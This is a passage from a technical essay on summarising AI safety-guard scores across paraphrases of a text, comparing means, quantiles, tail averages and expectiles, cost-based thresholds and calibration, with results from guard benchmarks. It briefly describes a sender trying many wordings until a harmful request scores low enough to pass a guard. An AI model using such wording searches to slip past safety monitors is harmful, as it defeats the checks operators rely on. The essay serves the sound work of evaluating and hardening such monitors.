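| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

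The increases are much smaller than the decreases, but far more texts were labelled safe than unsafe. Before training, Granite 8B had a flip rate of 0.06% among clearly safe texts, which requires more than 1,500 such texts. The rates for texts labelled unsafe all match fractions of small numbers, such as 13/22 for Llama Guard 8B and 31/39 for Llama Guard 1B, so those groups probably contained a few dozen texts each. The 36.1% and 14.9% are averages over the three score ranges, weighted equally regardless of how many texts each contains.

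After training, Llama Guard 1B's flip rate among texts it labelled unsafe matches 32/87. If these fractions reflect the true counts, the number of flips in this group barely changed, from 31 to 32, and the rate fell because the trained guard labelled more texts unsafe. Across all of the roughly 2,000 texts, the number with a flip would have risen from about 56 to about 87. These reconstructed counts are uncertain, but they suggest that an ordinary average over all texts would have shown this guard becoming less consistent.

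Scores within a set did move closer together, and some of that effect carried over to styles the guards had not seen in training. The researchers tested responses rewritten as Shakespearean verse, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. The flip rate among clearly unsafe originals fell for all six guards, from 84.9% to 27.3% in the best case, and it fell for five guards in the middle range. Among clearly safe originals, it fell for three guards and rose for three, including Granite 8B, where it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. That increase matters to an operator who worries about harmless users with an unusual way of writing.

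### Calibration

Skew-aware training also changed how well the scores work as probabilities. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) on BeaverTails:

| Guard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 28.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 42.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 44.4% |

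The average fell from 27.3% to 24.2%, while training on the mean left it unchanged and training on the median raised it to 28.7%. The Llama guards improved about as much as they do with temperature scaling, even though this method uses no labels and temperature scaling does. But both Granite guards got worse, and the larger one rose above 10%, the level beyond which Liu and colleagues say calibration is typically considered poor.

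Training seems to have made the scores less extreme, which would explain the results for all six guards more simply than the deep connection between consistency and calibration that Pinneri and Louizos see. The temperature that best calibrates a guard supports this, since it is above 1 when the guard is overconfident and below 1 when it is underconfident. It fell from 5.0, the highest value allowed, to about 3 for the Llama guards and from 0.96 to 0.57 for Granite 8B, but stayed at 5.0 for ShieldGemma. Less extreme scores improve calibration only if the guard was overconfident to begin with, and otherwise make it worse.

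Temperature scaling with labels restored the calibration of the larger Granite guard but not the smaller one. It brought the trained Granite 8B to an ECE of 4.5%, better than the original guard with or without scaling. The trained Granite 2B improved only to 7.3%, still worse than the original's 4.7%. Anyone who trains a guard this way should therefore recalibrate it before using the threshold 1/(1 + r).

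### The implied costs change with the skew

If an operator chose these percentiles to minimize pinball loss, each would imply a cost ratio r, the cost of rating a text too safe divided by the cost of rating it too unsafe. A level of q for the unsafe scores corresponds to r = q/(1 − q). The 25th percentile of the safety scores is a level of 0.75 for the unsafe scores, so r = 3. The 40th percentile gives r = 1.5, and the 75th gives r = 1/3, which makes rating a text too unsafe the worse error.

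The implied ratio therefore reverses when the tail changes sides, even though a miss does just as much harm either way. Unfortunately, the rule is most lenient when most paraphrases look safe and a few look dangerous, which is the pattern one would expect from a harmful text that most wordings disguise.

The nine-score example has this pattern. Its safety scores have a lower quartile of 0.65, a median of 0.85 and an upper quartile of 0.90. On the log-odds scale these become 0.62, 1.73 and 2.20, which gives a Bowley's skewness of −0.41. Because the set is left-skewed, the target is the 75th percentile, a safety score of 0.90 (an unsafe score of 0.10). Pinball loss at r = 4 instead gives an unsafe score of 0.70. Training on the 0.10 target would pull the two alarming unsafe scores, 0.70 and 0.92, down to 0.10.

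When most paraphrases look unsafe, the skew-aware target and the pinball estimate nearly agree. If the example's nine safety scores were unsafe scores instead, the target would be 0.90 and the estimate 0.92.

The jump between percentiles also means that raising one paraphrase's unsafe score can lower the unsafe target. Suppose the paraphrase with an unsafe score of 0.35 had scored 0.22 instead. The set would then be almost exactly symmetric on the log-odds scale, and the 40th percentile of the safety scores would give an unsafe target of about 0.2. Raising that score to 0.35 makes the set look more dangerous but halves the target to 0.10. The mean, the median and any fixed quantile never fall when a score rises.

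How often this happens depends on the cutoff between skewed and symmetric scores and on the percentiles chosen. The experiments give only one set of percentiles, as examples.

### A target for the main cluster

The best defence of the rule is that it is meant to estimate where the main cluster of scores lies, not to minimize the cost of a decision. This gives the guard one stable score to learn for all the wordings, and the operator can account for the costs later by setting the threshold.

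The rule estimates the cluster well in the example. Six of the nine unsafe scores lie between 0.05 and 0.20, and the median of those six is 0.11, close to the target of 0.10. The tail pulls the median of all nine up slightly, to 0.15, and the mean is 0.297, which falls in a gap between the scores.

In other cases, ignoring the tail is plainly right. The researchers wrote sets of refusals by hand and had Llama Guard 8B score them as replies to many prompts. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" had an average unsafe score of about 0.02, but for at least one prompt its score differed by 0.96 from that of a more formal refusal. No prompt makes that sentence dangerous, so the outlying score was an error, and a guard should learn to ignore it.

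The rule treats a correct alarm the same way. If a harmful response gets a high unsafe score in its original wording and its paraphrases get low ones, the set is left-skewed, and training pushes the guard to score the original as safe too. The lower miss rates on BeaverTails suggest that this wasn't the main effect, but ToxiGen's implicit insults are only one kind of harm. An operator can't undo this by lowering the threshold, since a guard that scores the text 0.10 in every wording will pass it at any r below 9.

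The defence also doesn't cover the 40th percentile. In a symmetric set of scores, the cluster's centre is the median, so setting the target below it makes a small allowance for the unequal costs of errors after all.

A fixed cautious quantile, such as the 25th or 40th percentile of the safety scores for every set, might work as well as the skew-aware target. The researchers compared the skew-aware target with the mean and the median, but not with a fixed quantile of this kind. Absolute-error loss pulls each score towards the target with equal force, so a target at the 25th percentile pulls three scores down for every one it pulls up, whatever the skew, and makes the guard more cautious overall. If a fixed quantile reduced misses by the same amount, measuring the skew would have added nothing.

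Training can also take the costs into account directly. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends self-training, in which a model learns from labels it generated itself, to objectives that weight errors unequally. It keeps a term that rewards consistent predictions on altered versions of an input, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the trained model does better on the weighted objective than the initial labels. A guard trained this way would have a stated cost for each kind of error that stayed the same across sets of paraphrases.

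## Act on the worst paraphrase or on the average of the tail

The most cautious summary is the highest unsafe score. An operator who uses it flags a text if any paraphrase's score reaches the threshold. In the nine-score example, the maximum is 0.92, so the text passes only if the threshold is above 0.92.

### One alarm for every wording

If nine wordings mean the same thing, they are either all unsafe or all safe, so a correct alarm about one applies to the other eight, however low their scores are. Averaging the scores can hide that alarm. *Beyond Average Safety* proves that a fixed share of severe failures can remain even when the average is low. For example, two scores of 0.85 and seven of 0 have a mean of 0.19, so an operator who averages would pass the text at a threshold of 0.2.

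The argument for acting on the worst paraphrase holds only if an alarm is likely to be correct, and the paraphrases that raise no alarm are evidence too. Suppose a guard raises an alarm on 30% of the wordings of an unsafe text and 5% of the wordings of a safe text, independently each time. Across nine paraphrases, a safe text is then about twice as likely as an unsafe text to produce exactly one alarm, so a single alarm is evidence of safety. Exactly two alarms are about four times as likely for an unsafe text. If the guard raised false alarms on only 0.5% of safe wordings, exactly one alarm would be more than three times as likely for an unsafe text.

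Another argument for taking the maximum is that the sender chooses the wording. Someone who wants to get a harmful request past a guard can try wordings until one scores low, and that low score is weak evidence that the request is safe because the sender searched for it. If the operator paraphrases the request and takes the maximum score, the sender has to find a request that scores low in every paraphrase.

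*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the mean and the worst case as two ends of one scale. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight from some scores to others but pays a price for moving away from equal weights. If the price is infinite, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. If shifting is free, all the weight goes to the worst score. For unsafe scores sᵢ and a price c, the value in between is

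c × log((1/n) × Σ e^(sᵢ/c)),

which is a form of the log-sum-exp function. For the nine scores it is 0.34 when c = 1, 0.56 when c = 0.2 and 0.81 when c = 0.05. The price describes how much freedom the adversary has, so an operator can't work it out from the cost ratio r.

### Tests that count only the worst wording

Some common safety measures are worst-case summaries. One is the label flip rate, since a single flipped paraphrase counts against a text. Another is any test that requires a model to handle every version of a request safely.

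*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used such a test on 20 language models. Its benchmark has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of one task. The dual-use version could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A set counts as safe only if the model responds safely to all three versions. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 did better on this stricter measure.

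The researchers also tested five wordings of each dual-use prompt and had another language model judge the responses. On average, all five responses were safe in 53.24% of sets, all five were unsafe in 21.39%, and the other 25.37% were mixed. A worst-case measure would therefore count 46.76% of sets as failures. The average share of unsafe responses must be lower, between 26.5% and 41.7%, because each mixed set contains only one to four unsafe responses.

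The worst case is a sensible measure here because a user needs only one wording that works. However, these figures describe responses, and a model may really have answered one wording safely and another unsafely. When a guard gives mixed verdicts on paraphrases that do mean the same thing, at least one verdict must be wrong. Some of the mixed sets of responses may also be grading errors. On dual-use prompts, the judging model's severity ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 points for a single human rater.

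### The price in false alarms

Suppose each paraphrase of a safe text has an independent 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. The chance that at least one of n paraphrases does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 37% for nine paraphrases and 54% for fifteen. To keep the overall rate at 5% with nine paraphrases, the operator would have to raise the threshold until each paraphrase had a 0.57% chance of a false alarm.

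Under the same assumption, the maximum removes almost all misses. If the guard misses 40% of unsafe wordings, the chance that it misses all nine is below 0.03%. But if only 2% of texts are unsafe, switching from one score to the maximum of nine prevents about 80 misses per 10,000 texts and adds about 3,130 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if r is above 39.

Assuming independence exaggerates both effects, because the same guard scores all the paraphrases and they share most of their content. Suppose 4% of safe texts set off the guard in every wording, and the rest have a 1% chance of doing so per wording. The false-alarm rate is still about 5% with one score, but acting on the worst score raises it only to 12% with nine paraphrases and 17% with fifteen. If every text that set off the guard in one wording did so in all of them, the rate would stay at 5%.

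The five responses in each *OpenSafeIntent* set were strongly dependent. If every response had the same independent chance of being unsafe, all five would have been safe in only 7% to 22% of sets. Uppaal and colleagues found that all five were safe in 53%.

Flip rates give a more direct estimate of how many flags using the maximum would add for guards. When a guard passes the original text at a threshold of 0.5, a flip means that the highest paraphrase score is above 0.5. Such flips were rare among clearly safe originals in the tests by Pinneri and Louizos, so using the maximum would have added very few flags for those texts. It would add more at a threshold of 0.2. The number also depends on the style of the paraphrases, since one untrained guard had a far higher flip rate for styles such as pirate talk.

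An operator who acts on the maximum score also gets a false-alarm rate at least as high as that of the worst wording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that polite, wordy requests lowered one guard's false-alarm rate by 4.8 percentage points and raised another's by 3.0, without changing how much harm either guard caught. Paraphrasing the instructions can increase false alarms much more. With the two versions of Hu's instructions described earlier, the maximum of Llama-3.1-8B's scores would flag at least 97% of harmless prompts.

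### The maximum depends on the search

Using the maximum makes sense if all the paraphrases have the same meaning, but a paraphrase that has become more harmful is likely to get the highest score. Such errors are hard to rule out because the automatic filter described earlier matched human ratings of similarity poorly. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that the paraphrases on which language models perform worst tend to lie further from the original prompt in the model's internal representation, even though they are meant to be equivalent. Training models to handle difficult paraphrases raised their worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, without extra computation at run time.

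The maximum also rises with the number of paraphrases, since another score can raise it but never lower it. Suppose a text's log-odds vary normally across wordings, with a mean of −2 (a score of 0.12) and a standard deviation of 1. The expected maximum of the log-odds then corresponds to a score of 0.37 with nine paraphrases, 0.43 with fifteen and 0.62 with a hundred. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the standard result that the expected maximum of n independent normal errors grows like √(2 log n) standard deviations for large n, which is slow but has no limit.

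*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some queries, a model produced its first harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. Because a longer search can turn up rarer failures, an operator who changes the number of paraphrases also has to reset the threshold for the maximum.

### The tail average

The quantile at level 0.8 rises less as the number of paraphrases grows, but it doesn't depend on how high the scores above it are. In the example, it would be 0.70 whether the top score were 0.71 or 0.99.

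The tail average, also called conditional value-at-risk, includes those scores. At level q it is the average of the highest share 1 − q of the scores:

tail average = (1/(1 − q)) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from q to 1,

where Q(u) is the quantile at level u. At level 0.8, the top fifth of nine scores is 1.8 scores, so the calculation uses all of the highest score and 0.8 of the next:

(0.92 + 0.8 × 0.70) / 1.8 = 0.82.

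*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) places this formula in a family of weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights all levels equally, a single quantile puts all the weight on one level, and the tail average spreads the weight evenly over the levels from q to 1. The tail average equals the mean when q is 0, and for nine scores it equals the maximum when q is 8/9 or higher.

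Using the tail average instead of the mean can make little difference to a ranking. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored 11 language models for social harm on 901 prompts and compared the mean with the average of the worst 5%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places, because Gemini had a higher mean (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower tail average (3.50 against 3.78). The researchers warn that their data can't distinguish the tail averages of some neighboring models.

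Gneiting proves that no loss function has the tail average as its only best estimate for every distribution. For example, the tail average at level 0.8 is the mean of the highest 20% of scores. It is 0.5 for ten scores of 0.5, and also for ten scores consisting of 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros. If some loss always had the tail average as its only best estimate, 0.5 would minimize the total loss for each list, and therefore for the two lists together. But the top four of the 20 combined scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the combined tail average is 0.6.

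This means an engineer can't train a model to predict the tail average from individual paraphrase scores in the way that pinball loss trains a model to predict a quantile. The engineer could instead calculate the tail average for each set of paraphrases first and use it as the target, or use a loss that estimates the quantile and the tail average together. An operator can still calculate the tail average at run time.

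### The expectile

The expectile does have a loss of its own, the squared error that charges r times as much for estimates that are too low. The best estimate x balances the total distances to the scores above and below it:

r × Σ max(sᵢ − x, 0) = Σ max(x − sᵢ, 0).

At r = 4, which corresponds to level 0.8, the expectile of the nine scores is 0.50. It is a weighted mean in which the two scores above 0.50 count four times and the other seven count once. Gneiting proves that, under mild conditions, the expectile is the only value that minimizes expected squared error with these weights, so a model can learn to predict it directly from the original text.

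The summaries respond differently when particular scores change:

| Summary | Original scores | Top score cut from 0.92 to 0.72 | Lowest five scores cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Quantile at level 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expectile at level 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Log-sum-exp, c = 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Tail average at level 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
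| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The expectile uses every score, so it is lower when most wordings look harmless. The tail average uses only the highest scores, so harmless-looking wordings don't lower it, and it depends heavily on the top score.

The expectile also works well when each text is either safe or unsafe. If a text is unsafe with probability p, its expectile is rp/(rp + 1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p reaches 1/(1 + r). A model trained on labelled texts with this loss could therefore use a threshold of 0.5 for any cost ratio, if it was trained with that ratio. The expectile of a set of paraphrase scores doesn't have this property, because those scores are not labels.

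### Experiments with worst-case scores

There is some experimental support for giving bad scores extra weight. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, compared ways to choose among several replies to the same prompt. One rule picked the reply with the highest average rating. Another used log-sum-exp to give low ratings more weight, which makes it a softened worst case. In a test with human raters, one group's ratings determined the choice and a separate group judged the result:

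| Prompts and rule | Average rating | Average over the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, mean | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| All prompts, softened worst case | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| Most disputed fifth, mean | 7.62 | 6.10 |
| Most disputed fifth, softened worst case | 8.18 | 7.43 |

Choosing replies by the softened worst case also gave a higher average rating than choosing them by their average, which is surprising. One likely reason is that, with few raters, the reply with the highest average may have scored that high by chance. A rule that penalizes widely spread ratings avoids some of those replies.

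Zou and colleagues also had a reward model score reworded copies of each reply, which is closer to scoring paraphrases with a guard. For replies by Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, the softened worst case reduced the average standard deviation across rewordings from 6.50 to 5.41, while the average reward fell slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46.

Giving more weight to the worst scores may help more when the scores describe different things. *DataShield* (2026) scores the risk of each token in a passage of training data, then combines the scores to decide what to mask. Using the maximum instead of the mean reduced later harm for all four models tested, from 25.8 to 12.1 on one measure for Phi-3-medium. *FACES* (2026) rates emotional-support replies on five qualities. Of the replies with the highest average scores, 2.4% had critical failures, but none of the replies ranked highest by rules that gave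 more weight to weak qualities did. One sentence can be harmful in an otherwise harmless passage, so its high score adds information the others lack. Paraphrases repeat the same content, so a lone high score is more likely to be a mistake.

Caution also had little downside in the *DARC* experiment because the system could always choose another reply. A guard doesn't have that option, and an operator who gives extra weight to high unsafe scores has to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold.

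## Whether the costs belong in the summary or in the threshold

An operator with r = 4 can account for the costs in the threshold, by comparing the mean of the paraphrase scores with 0.2, or in the summary, by comparing the 0.8 quantile of the scores with a threshold chosen for other reasons. The two calculations are more similar than they look, and the choice between them depends mostly on what the guard's scores measure.

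### One cut-off for two averages

Under the mean rule, the operator flags a text when

(1/n) × Σ sᵢ ≥ 1/(1 + r),

where the sᵢ are the unsafe scores of its n paraphrases. The quantile rule also needs a policy line t, the degree of unsafeness above which the operator wants to act. By the counting argument for votes, the quantile at level r/(1 + r) is above t exactly when

(1/n) × Σ vᵢ > 1/(1 + r),

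where vᵢ is 1 if sᵢ is above t and 0 otherwise. In both cases the operator averages something over the paraphrases and compares the result with 1/(1 + r). Ehm and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which a quantile forecast receives the same penalty at any line as the matching forecast of the probability of crossing it.

The first rule adds up the scores themselves, while the second counts the scores above the line. With the line at 0.5, a score of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the first sum and nothing to the second, and a score of 0.70 adds 0.70 to the first and 1 to the second. For the nine-score example, the averages are 0.297 and 0.222, so the operator flags the text under either rule.

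If a guard gives only scores near 0 or 1, the two averages are nearly equal. They differ more when scores fall in the middle. Nine scores of 0.3 lead to a flag under the mean rule but produce no votes under the quantile rule. Two scores of 0.55 and seven of 0.02 have a mean of only 0.138, but the two votes are enough for a flag under the quantile rule.

The mean score also equals the share of paraphrases that score above a line, averaged over every possible line between 0 and 1, because a score of 0.35, for example, is above 35% of those lines. An operator who thinks unsafeness is a matter of degree, but has no idea where to draw the line, could therefore use the mean too.

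### A label or a degree

If each text is labeled either safe or unsafe, minimizing pinball loss gives the cost-based threshold for probabilities. *Quantile Regression under Limited Dependent Variable* (Alejo and Montes-Rojas, 2021) describes a method by the economist Charles Manski that uses this to fit a classifier. At quantile level 0.8, each unsafe text the classifier flags adds 0.8 to a total, and each safe text it flags subtracts 0.2. The method chooses the classifier with the highest total.

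In Manski's model, the label depends on whether a hidden quantity, which we can think of as severity, crosses a line. The 0.8 quantile of severity is above the line exactly when the probability of crossing it is more than 0.2, so someone who knew the full distribution of severity could use either rule. An operator with paraphrase scores has to know whether each score estimates the probability of crossing the line or the severity.

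An engineer could train a guard with Manski's method. The total it maximizes jumps when a prediction crosses the threshold, which makes the maximum hard to find, so Alejo and Montes-Rojas replace the jump with a smooth curve. *Estimation and Applications of Quantiles in Deep Binary Classification* (2021) extends the approach to neural networks.

In other tasks, the correct answer is a level on a scale. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge the danger when a pilot wrongly repeats an air traffic controller's instruction. It ranks these repetitions, called readbacks, as correct, high risk, critical or extreme. For example, repeating "climb FL250" as "climb FL350" is critical, while leaving out the speed is only high risk. One of the paper's measures penalizes a model for each level by which it underrates the danger. The penalty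 is 1 for rating an extreme error as correct and one third for rating a critical error as high risk.

This measure doesn't penalize overrating, so a model that rated every readback extreme would score perfectly on it. Chang and colleagues also report accuracy, which would expose such a model. Pinball loss penalizes both overrating and underrating in a single measure.

A quantile also suits ordered levels because it depends only on their order. Suppose a readback has a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being extreme. If we number the levels from 0 to 3, the mean is 0.9, which is close to high risk, even though the readback has no chance of being at that level. The mean would also change if we spaced the levels differently, while the 0.8 quantile is "extreme" under any spacing.

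### What a guard's number measures

Most open guards output a probability for the word "unsafe" after training on texts labelled safe or unsafe. For these guards, it fits better to read the score as the probability of the label, and to take the mean across paraphrases and set the threshold by the costs. Pinneri and Louizos also describe their guards' scores as probabilities, but summarize them with quantiles.

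Some operators still treat these probabilities as measures of severity and raise the threshold for a more permissive policy. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 4,000 prompts and responses that human annotators had sorted into five severity levels. The strict policy allows only benign texts, while the loose one also allows low and moderate severity. Even with a separate threshold chosen on validation data for each guard and policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

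Part of that drop comes from the lower share of unsafe texts rather than from severity. Half of the texts are unsafe under the strict policy but a quarter are under the loose one, and F1 usually falls when unsafe texts are rarer. A guard with 15% misses and 10% false alarms under both policies would have an F1 of 0.87 under the strict policy and 0.79 under the loose one. The result still suggests that a high probability of being unsafe is a poor guide to how unsafe a text is.

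Ding and colleagues instead trained a guard, FlexGuard, to rate severity from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. They call its scores calibrated, meaning that they match severity levels rather than frequencies. An operator who used the cost-based threshold for r = 4 would set FlexGuard's threshold at 20 and unintentionally adopt the strict policy.

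Commercial services also differ in whether their scores measure severity or confidence, and you can't tell which from the number alone. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, the content filters in Amazon Bedrock return a severity score, which rates the content, not the model's certainty. It takes only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 would flag every nonzero score. The personal information filter in the same service returns a confidence score. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs to a category.

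Google reports separate scores for the probability and severity of harm. In an example from its *Safety and content filters*, a response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. By default, blocking through the programming interface uses both scores, while the settings in Google's cloud console use only the probability. *Safety settings*, Google's guide to another version of the interface, also describes blocking on probability alone. It explains that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader may find the second sentence more severe.

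An operator therefore has to read the documentation before choosing a summary, and even a score described as confidence may need calibration. Hu found that the general-purpose models in his benchmark needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to correct their overconfidence. Under those corrections, a true probability of 0.2 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.023 for OLMo-2-7B and about 0.000004 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a threshold of 0.2 on the raw scores would be much too high for both models. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe using the threshold for a reliable forecast without checking its reliability as taking the forecast at face value. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, however, so votes counted at 0.5 stay the same.

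### Every summary on the nine scores

This table gives the verdicts for the nine-score example at r = 4. The threshold of 0.2 comes from the costs, while 0.5 represents a policy threshold that doesn't depend on them.

| Summary | Value | Does r set the summary? | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.297 | No | Flag | Pass |
| Mean of the log-odds, converted back | 0.247 | No | Flag | Pass |
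| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 0.243 | No | Flag | Pass |
| Mean without the two highest and two lowest | 0.184 | No | Pass | Pass |
| Median | 0.15 | No | Pass | Pass |
| Skew-aware training target | 0.10 | No | Pass | Pass |
| Log-sum-exp, c = 0.2 | 0.56 | No | Flag | Flag |
| Maximum | 0.92 | No | Flag | Flag |
| Quantile at level 0.8 | 0.70 | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| Expectile at level 0.8 | 0.502 | Yes | Flag | Flag |
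| Tail average at level 0.8 | 0.82 | Yes | Flag | Flag |

If the summary doesn't depend on r, the threshold has to account for the costs, so the relevant verdict is the one at 0.2. Using the mean with a threshold of 0.5 ignores the costs altogether. If the summary does depend on r, the relevant verdict is the one at 0.5. The maximum and log-sum-exp are special cases because they are cautious whatever r is, and a threshold of 0.2 makes them more cautious.

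The operator should flag this text under both the mean and the 0.8 quantile when each is used with its proper threshold. The text passes only under summaries that are largely unaffected by the two highest scores. For this text, keeping or discarding those scores matters more than whether the costs are in the summary or in the threshold.

### Counting the costs twice

Suppose that seven paraphrases score 0.05 and two score 0.25. The mean is 0.094, so the text passes at a threshold of 0.2. The 0.8 quantile is 0.25, so the text also passes at a policy line of 0.5. But an operator who compares the quantile with 0.2 will flag the text. That operator applies the four-to-one cost ratio twice, once to pick the eighth-lowest score and again to lower the threshold. If 0.094 is the right probability, the expected cost is 0.91 false alarms for flagging and 0.38 for passing.

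The error can be much larger. With many paraphrases, the 0.8 quantile reaches 0.2 when just over a fifth of the scores are at least 0.2, even if all the others are zero. The mean can then be as low as about 0.04, and flagging at that probability makes sense only if the cost ratio is at least 24. In general, counting the costs twice can raise the effective cost ratio from r to almost r² + 2r, so an intended ratio of 9 could become almost 99.

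An operator could easily miss this in testing because it affects only texts whose scores vary. If all nine scores are 0.3, the quantile and the mean are both 0.3, and comparing either with 0.2 counts the costs once.

Moving the quantile's threshold back to 0.5 doesn't solve the problem if the scores are probabilities. The text with nine scores of 0.3 would then pass, at an expected cost of 1.2 false alarms, compared with 0.7 for flagging it. A higher quantile adds caution only when the scores are spread out, and here they are identical. For probability scores, the quantile is therefore too cautious for some texts with a threshold of 0.2 and not cautious enough for others with a threshold of 0.5. The mean doesn't have this problem, provided it is the right probability.

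The costs can also be counted twice when some of the caution comes from the guard's developer. An operator who switches Qwen3Guard to its strict mode and then flags a text on two alarms out of nine adds caution twice. The same happens when an operator lowers the threshold of a guard that its developer already trained towards a cautious percentile.

### When the costs change

Operators differ in what content they allow and in how they weigh errors. Ding and colleagues point out that X allows consensual adult content if users label it, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. If one of these communities sent flagged posts to a moderator instead of removing them, false alarms would do less harm and r would rise, but its rules on sexual content would not change.

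An operator who stores only the mean can still change r later by moving the threshold. An operator who stores only the 0.8 quantile can move the threshold but can't change r. At r = 3, for example, the rule needs the seventh score, 0.35, which the operator can't work out from the eighth. Storing all nine scores lets the operator change either r or the threshold later, and takes almost no extra space.

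A model that predicts several quantiles of severity is similarly flexible. Alejo and Montes-Rojas estimate the probability of crossing a line as the share of predicted quantiles above it. If a model predicts 19 evenly spaced quantiles and four are above the operator's line, the probability is about 21%, which the operator can compare with 1/(1 + r) for any r.

Training is less flexible because Pinneri and Louizos choose the percentile before they fine-tune the guard, and fine-tuning pulls the scores for different wordings together. An operator can still move the threshold, but rescoring the paraphrases won't recover the original spread, so changing the percentile means retraining from the original guard. A developer who supplies many operators therefore has a reason to leave the costs out of the training target and let each operator set a threshold. In the experiments on guards, however,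 training toward the mean or the median, the targets that don't deliberately favor caution, slightly lowered accuracy.

A threshold can also go out of date even when the costs haven't changed. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores and warns that policies based on them may need recalibration. Google doesn't change the configurable filter for a model version after releasing it, so an operator using that filter needs to recheck the threshold mainly when moving to a new version.

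### When the guard answers only yes or no

If a guard returns only labels, the operator can still count alarms across paraphrases, and at r = 4, two alarms out of nine are enough. This rule depends on the guard's built-in cut-off matching the operator's policy line. With a model that flags as readily as Llama-3.1-8B, a two-alarm rule would flag nearly everything.

If the model can follow instructions, the operator can ask it to state its confidence. Hu compared this with asking the same question five times and measuring how often the answers agreed. He ranked the items by confidence and averaged the error rate as he progressively set aside the least certain ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, this average was 0.067 with stated confidence and 0.115 with agreement among answers. Stated confidence gave a lower average than agreement for five of the six models, perhaps because five answers allow only three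 levels of agreement. Token probabilities gave the lowest average for all six, but some services don't provide them. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model, so it may be the better input for a cost-based threshold.

The wording of the question can shift the hidden cut-off. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" and tested four models on three benchmarks. In four of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model's main type of error reversed. On a benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B went from 3% false alarms and 80% misses to 73% false alarms and 2% misses. An operator who relies on labels should measure both error rates again after any change to the prompt, even one this small.

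With one query and one label per text, the remaining way to account for the costs is to choose a different guard. Accuracy is a poor basis for that choice:

| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Qwen and gpt-5.4-mini are almost equally accurate, but Qwen makes about twice as many false alarms and gpt-5.4-mini more than twice as many misses. By Hu's cost formula, at r = 4 gpt-5.4-mini has the lower cost when fewer than about 17% of texts are unsafe, and Qwen does above that. If only 2% are unsafe, Qwen has the lower cost only when r is above about 41.

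The same calculation works for dedicated guard models. Llama Guard 3 had a false alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%, while WildGuard's rates were 13.1% and 10.9%. At r = 4, Llama Guard 3 has the lower expected cost when fewer than about 8% of texts are unsafe. That cutoff may be higher on new text, because WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks and its error rates may be worse on text it hasn't seen.

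## What disagreement among paraphrases means

The two highest scores in the nine-score example may be errors by the guard, or they may reflect a harm that it missed in the other wordings. The median suits the first case but not the second. Alternatively, the model that wrote the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, making those two paraphrases more dangerous than the original.

If a paraphrase changed the meaning, its score and the original's may both be correct, but for different texts. The operator should drop such paraphrases whatever they scored. Taking the median gives nearly the same result as dropping them when only a few have drifted, but it fails when most drift in the same direction. For example, a model that softens what it rephrases could turn a violent message into eight mild ones, leaving the original as the outlier. Only the original is certain to have the right meaning,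 so the operator should also keep its score separately.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Pinneri and Louizos used a paraphrase filter with a precision of only 64%, meaning that 64% of the pairs it accepted had human similarity ratings of at least 4 out of 5. The filter also rejected 145 of the 338 pairs with such ratings. Precision rose to 92% when they kept only the pairs it accepted with at least 98% confidence, but that left 24 pairs, which included only 6.5% of the 338 highly rated ones.

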